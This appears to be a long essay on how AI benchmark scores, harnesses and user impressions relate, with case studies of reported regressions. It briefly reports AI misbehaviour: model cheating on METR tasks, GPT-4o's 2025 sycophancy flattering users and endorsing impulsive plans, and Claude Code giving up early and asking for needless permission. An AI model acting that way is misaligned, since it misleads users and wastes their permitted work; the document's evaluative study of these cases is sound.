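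At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes, but at 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not much more capable than its best rivals. That is a reasonable expert opinion, but a reader can't reproduce it by rerunning a test.

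METR believes that how much a model cheats can also depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the task instructions.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player uses with the number that people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score on the same games was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

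The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes a long history. The choice of harness affected scores more than the setting that controls how much the model reasons. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with that setting at "none", far above its score in the Standard harness at "max".

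ARC Prize publishes both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, also retain reasoning and condense long conversations, so the higher score came from conditions closer to those in which most people form their impressions of an OpenAI model. Treating all models alike made the comparison fairer but the test less like ordinary use. The Provider Adapter harness still tests models outside the finished product, so it can miss faults that the product introduces.

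Comparing scores across harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. TNW had published the same comparison without that caveat. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. Astra is still far ahead, so the harness explains only part of the gap, and anyone who felt that Astra was much better at such games was right.

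### Elicitation as a procedure

A benchmark usually tests a model in one fixed set-up, whereas elicitation uses many. Systematic testers first decide what behaviour they are looking for and what would count as finding it. They then vary the wording, system prompt, tools and settings, and try each combination several times. They record everything they tried, including the failures, so that readers can see how hard they searched.

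OpenAI's check for contamination in SWE-bench Verified worked much like this. It looked for details of a problem or its solution that a model could produce only from memory. For each problem, GPT-5 questioned three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). It had 15 turns to vary the system prompt, the question, or the first words of the model's answer, and could adapt to what earlier turns had revealed. A second model judged how much each answer revealed. Because GPT-5 had been given the solution, another judge checked that its questions didn't reveal too much of it. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some problems.

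A positive result like this is strong evidence, since a model that recites a fix word for word must have seen it. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a short test can easily miss something rare. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, a tester can only say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 14%, and only for that prompt and those tools. A failed attempt therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the model may be capable of a lot more.

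A model's benchmark score can be far below its ability, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the low scores puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished much longer games, such as Pokémon FireRed. The company's researchers read records of the attempts and found two causes. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of dropping its oldest moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text.

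The weights were the same in both tests, so both 13.3% and 38.3% are lower bounds on the model's ability. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, and a company is more likely to investigate a disappointing score than a flattering one. But the explanation is specific enough to check, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support it. The investigation also started from something like an impression, because people who had watched the model play other games didn't believe the score.

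An expert who explores a model freely does many of the same things. She rewords a request that failed, follows up a strange answer, and gets better with practice. But she can also change what she is looking for as she goes. This makes her more likely to notice a fault that nobody had thought to test for, such as Mythos Preview's serial stories in reply to "hi". It also makes her conclusions harder to assess, because she can always find something remarkable if she hasn't decided in advance what would count, and she seldom records the attempts that produced nothing of interest.

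Expert exploration and systematic elicitation also share two weaknesses. Both show that a behaviour is possible but not how often ordinary users will meet it, since 15 turns of determined questioning don't resemble a normal conversation. Both can also produce false findings if the tester picks the best result from many. For example, if 20 equally good prompts each have a true accuracy of 60% and are tested on 100 questions, the best will score about 69% by luck, assuming their errors are independent. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

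A fair comparison between models also requires equal effort in setting up each one. If a developer spends a month finding the best set-up for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, part of the difference in scores will come from that unequal effort.

### How well benchmarks predict what people prefer

Even a benchmark without these errors might not measure what users care about. One way to check is to see whether people prefer the models that score higher. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared 160 benchmark scores with human ratings of four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Paid annotators compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5, on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair, on a scale from 1 to 7.

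In every broad area of use, average benchmark scores correlated strongly with average human ratings. Within those areas, however, ratings for safety and for handling prompts designed to bring out dishonest or harmful answers tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into such answers, or that the safety tests are poor. Ratings for help with language and for open-ended factual questions were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks.

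These results are much less informative than the number of annotators suggests, because there were only four models. They came from one family and ranged from 7 to 70 billion weights, so anything that improves with size will correlate with anything else that does. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical. The study compared 160 benchmarks with 55 human ratings, so about 370 of the 8,800 pairs would match perfectly by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, but data on four models cannot produce more than three. They warn that the small sample may limit how far the findings generalise.

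*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study with a more realistic vote. The researchers had ten AI agents each turn the same unfinished model into a chat assistant. They ran 20 benchmarks on the resulting models and asked conference visitors and online volunteers to compare answers without seeing the models' names. For each of 12 benchmarks, they calculated how far a model had moved from the unfinished model's score towards that of NVIDIA's own finished version, and they took the median as its overall progress. The rankings by progress and by human rating had a correlation of 0.73. With ten models, a correlation above about 0.65 is unlikely to arise by chance.

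Individual benchmarks varied widely in how closely they correlated with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, in which an LLM judge rates answers to chat requests, but 0.10 and −0.30 for two mathematics competitions. The model with the best score on one of the competitions came eighth of ten in the human ratings, partly because it reasoned for so long that it sometimes ran out of space for its answer and gave a short or forced one. WildBench may match the human ratings so closely partly because its judge and the voters both prefer longer answers. People chose the longer answer in 72% of the votes that had a winner.

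Other studies also suggest that a benchmark predicts preferences best when it resembles what people are doing. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated above 0.80 with people's rankings of models in Basque. The correlation was especially strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. For English benchmarks, the correlation was positive but not statistically significant, and for Spanish ones there was none on average. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), scores on exam questions in Estonian had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, though the ratings came from only 47 prompts.

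The match is looser in a study that uses a much larger source of votes. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) had LLM judges rank models by comparing each with a reference model, and checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena's. The average Kendall's tau was 0.48, which means the judges and the public ordered a pair of models the same way about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A good match on the overall order can still hide differences that matter to a user. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared 13 models and found that the average of eight skill scores tracked their Arena ratings closely, but models with similar ratings could have quite different strengths.

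### Why a high correlation says little about two neighbouring versions

People usually want to know whether this month's version is better than last month's, and correlations across very different models are a poor guide to that. Suppose that a benchmark score and a human rating each reflect a model's general quality plus something of their own, such as a liking for long answers. If the spread in general quality has a standard deviation of Q and each measure's own part has a standard deviation of E, the correlation between them is

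Q² ÷ (Q² + E²).

In the table, the models become more alike while E stays fixed at 3 points. The last column gives the chance that the benchmark and the human ratings rank two models in the same order, assuming all the quantities are normally distributed.

| Models compared | Q | Correlation | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different models | 10 | 0.92 | 87% |
| Similar models | 2 | 0.31 | 60% |
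| Nearly equal versions | 1 | 0.10 | 53% |

The benchmark is equally accurate in all three rows. It predicts preferences well in the top row because the differences between the models are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects preference. In the bottom row, a user who relied on the benchmark would choose the version she prefers only slightly more often than by chance.

Something similar may happen with finished products. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically reliable difference in user satisfaction between the three leading chat services, although their models keep changing places in benchmark rankings. Differences in the services' price and design could hide a real effect of the models on satisfaction.

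Huang and colleagues compared neighbouring versions of the same models. They gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it, then repeated the benchmarks and the blind voting. The correlation between a model's change in benchmark progress and its change in human rating was −0.19. They call the changes unrelated, which is slightly too strong because, with only ten models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.5. A change is also harder to measure than a level because it contains the errors of two measurements. Still, the results don't support the idea that a small gain on benchmarks means a gain with users.

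Two of the ten models illustrate how voter ratings and benchmark progress diverged. The one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points with voters, relative to NVIDIA's version, but only 4 points in benchmark progress. Its typical answer had grown from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the comparison already adjusted for length. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters and lost 18 in benchmark progress. Much of that loss came from formatting. On GPQA Diamond, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final "Answer:" line that the scoring program looks for, compared with 80 before. The model had changed, but it would be wrong to conclude from the scores alone that it had lost scientific knowledge.

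Benchmarks also showed that the MiniMax-trained model gave more useful help with harmful requests, a change the votes did not reflect. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures such help, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Visitors' ratings of the model went up, but few visitors would have had reason to make such requests.

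## Cases in which impressions and measurements disagreed

In the *RSI Arena* study, a benchmark detected a change in safety that voters had little chance of noticing. Conversely, users or testers of commercial models have sensed problems that the developers' measurements missed. In the best-documented cases, they were right that something had changed, but less reliable about what it was and mostly guessing about the cause. Developers usually decide which cases to document, so these cases don't show how often complaints are right in general.

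### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on matters such as maths, coding and personality. Results also looked good in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while, and none of the launch tests measured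 it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the staff's impressions and launched the update.

The testers had detected a real change but described it too vaguely for anyone to know what to test. A complaint about tone and style could refer to flattery or to too many emojis. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes to the training looked beneficial separately but together made the model more sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers.

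If this is right, the A/B test was a bad way to catch the fault, because OpenAI counts thumbs-up ratings, among other things, in such tests. A model trained to earn them will tend to earn them even when its advice is poor. The A/B result also came from human impressions. Ordinary users disagreed with OpenAI's own experts about the model, and OpenAI trusted the users.

Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. He is right about this launch, but it is hard to say how much weight a tester's unease deserves in general. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. The testers' warning should have counted for a lot if this was the only update they said felt off, but it would have meant little if they had said the same about all five. OpenAI doesn't say which was the case.

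OpenAI now says it may block a launch over behavioural faults such as deception or a bad personality. It has committed to acting on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and by August it could measure the percentage of GPT-5's responses that flattered people.

### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began saying that Claude's answers had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by the end of the month, developers were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some suspected that Anthropic was lowering the model's quality to save computing power, or had quietly swapped it for another.

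Anthropic's evaluations had not shown a decline, but the company investigated because users kept reporting one. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the three overlapping bugs the company found. One of them, starting on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long documents. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

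The other two bugs arrived on 25 and 26 August and affected how the models chose words. One occasionally made a very unlikely word probable, so an answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting. The other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. This second bug depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

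When the routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a benchmark had almost no chance of revealing it. If Sonnet 4 normally got 80% of questions right and every misrouted request got a wrong answer, the score would fall only to 79.4%. The real fall would have been smaller, because misrouted requests got worse answers but not necessarily wrong ones, and Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. At 16%, the same worst-case assumption gives a score of 67%. Most benchmarks would show that drop, but only if the test questions passed through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that the public uses.

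Users were better placed to notice the errors because they came in clusters. Once the system had sent a person's request to a wrong server, it tended to send follow-up requests there too, so one programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing unusual. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. A fault of this kind should produce contradictory reports, and Anthropic did find the reports contradictory and confusing.

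The people who noticed a decline were right, and some described it precisely. A report of a Thai word in an English answer is much more useful than a complaint that Claude has become stupid, because it suggests a fault in how the system picks words. Specific reports were especially important because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers may read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback.

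Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If this is true, the suspicion of throttling was wrong. Outsiders can't verify the claim, but the bugs explain the reported symptoms without throttling.

The post-mortem doesn't support every complaint from that month either. By its account, none of the three bugs affected the Opus models before 25 August. Someone who found Opus 4.1 worse on 15 August must have been reacting to something else, perhaps a chance run of poor responses or other people's complaints.

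### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Half a year later, users complained about Claude Code. One user quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* called it "superficial and stupid", and another wasn't sure whether the tool had got worse or whether the trouble came from mixing several tasks in one long conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes in the harness. The weights and the API were unaffected this time.

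| Change | In force (2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| System-prompt line that limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

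At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's daily use reproduced the problems. Many employees were not using the public version of the tool. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and later resumed. An unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

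The lower effort setting was different because users' impressions agreed with Anthropic's measurements. The company's tests had already shown that the setting made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster. Anthropic considered this a good trade and announced the change in a message inside the tool, but users disagreed with the company about how much the small loss of quality mattered.

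A test can also miss a change because it runs at a different reasoning setting from the one people use. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A company that tested only with reasoning on could therefore honestly report no change while customers who had turned it off saw one. Kaplan induced the change on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in products.

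The system prompt line about length is the weakest part of Anthropic's explanation. Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One of many evaluations may well show a small drop by chance, though finding it in two models makes chance less likely. A single user could not have noticed an average drop of that size in four days, because telling a success rate of 80% from one of 77% takes about 2,900 tasks for each version, at the usual error rates. Either the harm was much larger on some tasks, or people who complained that week had noticed something else.

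InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* treats one Reddit user's experience as confirmation. The user claimed that the length instructions were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them, and reported better results with a script that counteracted them. But this was an unblinded test by one person, who knew when the script was running and what it was supposed to do.

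### An audit by a user

Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 files of her Claude Code sessions, which contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool uses. According to InfoQ's summary, she found that the model had shifted from studying the code before changing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that the number of times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

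Laurenzo's record is much better evidence than a general feeling of decline, because other people can check her claim against the numbers. The rise in early exits fits the date of the change in reasoning effort, and InfoQ finds that the symptoms she reported match the causes Anthropic later identified. However, she dated the start of the decline to around February, before any of those changes. Her work may have become harder, or Anthropic may have missed a cause. It is hard to distinguish these explanations using a record of ordinary use, because the tasks change along with the tool. Rerunning a fixed set of old tasks would have helped to separate them.

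She linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that this change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. If so, she detected a real decline and described it well, but blamed the wrong one of several changes made at about the same time.

Other users again suspected Anthropic of saving money. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, published before the post-mortem, reports that Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team denied that the company weakens its models to cope with peak demand. In the post-mortem, Anthropic repeats that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it did choose to make Claude Code reason less by default, which lowered quality. Anthropic denies the suspected motive and says it wanted to stop long delays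 and help customers stay within their usage limits. A commenter quoted by InfoQ calls the concern about delays "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs in idle sessions. Faster answers and lower costs both come from doing less computation, so measuring the model's output could not show which one the company wanted.

### GPT-4 in 2023

People made such accusations before Claude Code existed. In the spring and early summer of 2023, many enthusiasts became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and a rumour spread widely that OpenAI had degraded it to save money. OpenAI denied this. Then Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* and reported a large drop on some tasks, which many readers took as proof.

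In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Routine retraining can change which prompts bring out an ability that the model still has. They also found a serious flaw in the main test. The models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself), and all 500 were. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They argued that neither version could do the task, and that the March version scored higher on the original test only because it nearly always answered "prime".

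A later version of the study by Chen and colleagues uses 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. This may not answer the objection, because the two teams chose their non-primes differently. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. A rule that labels these numbers "not prime" and everything else "prime" gets all the primes and 67% of the non-primes right, an average of about 84%, which matches GPT-4's earlier score.

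The score doesn't show whether GPT-4 used such a rule, and neither do the model's written steps. For 19,997, GPT-4 listed the primes to check and then stated that none of them divided the number. Chen and colleagues count this as correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model never did the divisions.

A second test in the paper's later version, which is harder to pass by guessing, asked GPT-4 to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and its average response shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version stopped providing it. Asking for steps raised accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June, so the March version could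 probably do the task by working through it. Finding out whether the June version had lost this ability would require a prompt that made it write out the steps, to see whether its accuracy recovered.

There is no reasonable doubt that something had changed. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so Kaplan argues that any claim of drift needs a "null test", which compares two samples from the same version. Chen and colleagues ran something close to a null test. Kaplan notes that when they asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. By comparison, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed between March and June.

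GPT-4 improved at questions that require combining several facts, so "worse" was a poor description of the change as a whole. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The reported decline in coding was partly due to the scoring method. The June version added text around its code, and the test checked whether the whole answer would run as a program, not whether the code was correct. The researchers did not claim that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 on purpose.

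It is also unclear whether users had noticed the changes that the study measured. One of its tasks was counting happy numbers, which few people ask a chatbot to do. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that users were seeing more of the model's flaws as the novelty wore off. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that users' established prompts had stopped working, which feels much like a loss of ability. Each explanation could be true of different users, but nobody recorded enough of the original complaints to find out.

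Models still change without a new name. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A user's claim that a model changed without an announcement is therefore plausible.

### Mode collapse and the wrong culprit

An earlier case concerns variety, which most benchmarks don't measure because they score each answer separately. In November 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, argued in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same response where the original GPT-3 gave many different ones. Text-davinci-002 was trained to follow instructions. When janus asked it for a random number, for example, it strongly favoured one in particular. janus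 relied on measurement as well as impressions, and examined the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words.

janus attributed the sameness to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. But OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. It had trained the model to imitate examples written by people and its own best-rated answers, and janus added a correction to the post. The detection and the description were right, and the explanation was wrong for this model.

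The guess that RLHF reduces variety turned out to be reasonable for other models. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF produced substantially less varied output than training on examples alone. Among newer models, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 leading models gave less varied answers than human writers, and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that different companies' models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. These studies support janus's original observation, but they don't show that RLHF caused what janus saw in text-davinci-002.

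### False alarms

In late 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints on 8 December. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* quotes the company as saying that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness wasn't intentional. Some users proposed what became known as the "winter break" theory, that the model had learned from human writing that people slow down in December.

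Rob Lynch, a developer, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo gets lazier in December by giving it the same coding task and a false date in either May or December. The December answers were about 5% shorter, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that answer lengths aren't normally distributed, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*. This matters little because averages of large samples are close to normally distributed even when individual lengths aren't. His other objections are more serious. He could not reproduce the result, and he thought the difference was too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*.

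The winter break explanation failed, but the complaint about the model's behaviour may still have been correct. In January 2024 OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo that it said would reduce "laziness".

Measurements can also cause false alarms. Okoth's *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (2026), published on 13 April 2026 during the Claude Code episode, describes a popular post in which the company BridgeMind claimed that Anthropic had weakened the model. On BridgeMind's test of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. But Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* explains that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft compared the results on the six tasks that appeared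 in both runs and found little change.

The post was bad evidence for a suspicion that was partly right, since Anthropic soon confirmed that Claude Code had been getting worse results. People who already believed in the decline had little reason to check a number that supported their view. Anyone who then saw the number refuted might have wrongly concluded that users had imagined the whole decline.

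The complaints about OpenAI's Codex in autumn 2025 are harder to classify. One user in the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* called it "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks", while others wrote that it kept hanging, which is a different problem. OpenAI had seen no sign of a decline in its own use or its main product statistics, but it had a team of engineers investigate for a week. It moved all its staff to the same set-up as customers and reviewed more than 100 reports a day. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the team found no large fault that would explain a consistent decline.

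The Codex investigation did find several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate each time it condensed a long conversation into a summary to free up space, and a growing share of sessions relied on this. Users could therefore have had a worse experience without any change in the model. Most users who reported a general decline seem to have been wrong that it was general, but some had encountered a real fault.

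Even this investigation, which found nothing large, may have missed something. A programmer, Fitch, writes that OpenAI released a regression on 1 October that was still there when the report appeared. By his account, in certain set-ups, the commands that Codex ran on a user's computer could silently lose some of that computer's settings, and nobody traced the problem until January 2026.

### What a flat tracker result means

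Independent trackers run the same test on a product every day and could in principle distinguish real regressions from false alarms. Marginlab's tracker gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. It runs Claude Code directly, without a custom harness, so it can detect faults in the product as well as in the model. Flawed tasks are less of a problem here than in a ranking of models, because they affect today's score and last month's in much the same way.

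Marginlab's daily samples are too small to detect small changes. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the result from a day's 50 tasks has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to count as evidence of a change. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points for four weeks (1,400 tasks). The line about length in Claude Code's system prompt was in force for only four days, or 200 tasks. The threshold for that many tasks would be about 7 points, so a drop of 3 points would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

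A tracker that shows no change therefore rules out a large, general decline, but often little else. It doesn't measure tone, and it doesn't cover sessions left idle for an hour unless its tasks include one. Trackers also produce false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, daily testing of an unchanging model will flag about 18 days a year, half of them as declines.

### The selection problem

Nearly all the evidence that users' complaints are right comes from companies that investigated and found a fault. A company that finds nothing has little reason to publish a long report, and it may never investigate a complaint that fades after a few days. The Codex report is an exception, but readers who know only the famous post-mortems will overestimate how often users are right.

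Conversely, a justified complaint can look like a false alarm if nobody finds the fault behind it, and Fitch's account suggests that this happens. Whether a complaint was confirmed is therefore an imperfect guide to whether it was right.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a product has a real regression in 5% of weeks. Complaints spike in 80% of those weeks, and also in 20% of the weeks when nothing is wrong, because of a viral post, an outage or a rival's launch. Over 1,000 weeks:

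| | Complaints spike | No spike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real regression | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No regression | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 spikes in complaints, 40 (17%) reflect a real regression. Users in this example notice four out of five regressions, but most spikes are false alarms because weeks without a regression are much more common. A spike still raises the chance of a regression from 5% to 17%, and a quiet week lowers it to about 1%.

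Now suppose the company publishes a report on 30 of the 40 justified spikes and only 5 of the other 190. The public sees 35 reports, and 30 of them (86%) confirm the complaints. Someone who relied on these reports would conclude that most spikes are justified, when only about one in six is.

The 17% depends heavily on how common regressions are, and for some products an assumed rate of 5% of weeks may be too low. Anthropic's two post-mortems together cover about 13 weeks, a quarter of the year that ended in April 2026. If regressions occur in 25% of weeks and the other figures stay the same, 57% of spikes in complaints reflect a real regression. But many of those 13 weeks had faults that affected few users, and nobody has measured how often complaints about Claude spike when nothing is wrong.

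Such spikes are probably common. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), from a site critical of AI, collected Reddit complaints from a single week in August 2026 about Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude. Some concerned prices and usage limits, which anyone can look up. Others, such as the complaint that Perplexity had "gotten lazy", need testing. If none of the five products got worse but each had a 20% chance of a spike in any given week, a person following all five would still see a spike in complaints about at least one of them in about two weeks out of three.

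The content of complaints can be better evidence of a regression than their number. In the invented example, suppose that several users separately report the same odd symptom, such as Thai words in English answers, in half of the spikes with a real regression and in 5% of the others. About 20 spikes with a real regression and 9.5 without one would then include such reports, so a spike that includes them would reflect a real regression 68% of the time.

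## Making human judgement systematic

Complaints are hard to interpret because nobody records what people tried, and users with nothing to complain about stay silent. Researchers can avoid both problems and still rely on human judgement by deciding in advance where the prompts will come from, what the judges will see and how to count the verdicts.

### Blind voting on Arena

The voting site Chatbot Arena was renamed Arena in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. Arena counts more than 82 million votes so far. The site reveals the two models' names only after a visitor votes, then picks a new pair, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors can also compare models by name, but those votes don't affect the ranking. Arena also discards votes in which an answer gave away a model's identity and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary, according to its *Leaderboard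 Changelog*.

A plain win rate would make a model look too good if it mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians developed for paired comparisons. Every language model gets a rating, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A wins two-thirds of its votes against B, and B wins three-quarters of its votes against C, then a − b = ln(2) = 0.69 and b − c = ln(3) = 1.10. Adding these gives a − c = 1.79, so A should beat C 86% of the time, even if no visitor compared the two. With real votes, a program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Arena then converts the ratings to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%.

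The formula assumes that a single number can capture how each model compares with the others. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of ratings can fit the votes. A single rating also cannot show whether beginners and experienced programmers prefer different models, as the results of Itzhak and colleagues suggest they might. Arena partly addresses this by publishing separate rankings, including eight for different occupations and one for the 5.5% of prompts that it classes as expert-level.

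### Correcting for length and formatting

In August 2024 the research group behind the site wanted to know why Claude ranked so low when "anecdotal experience" suggested that it was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tests whether voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. It adds features of the two answers to the formula, so that for length alone it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a − b + γz))),

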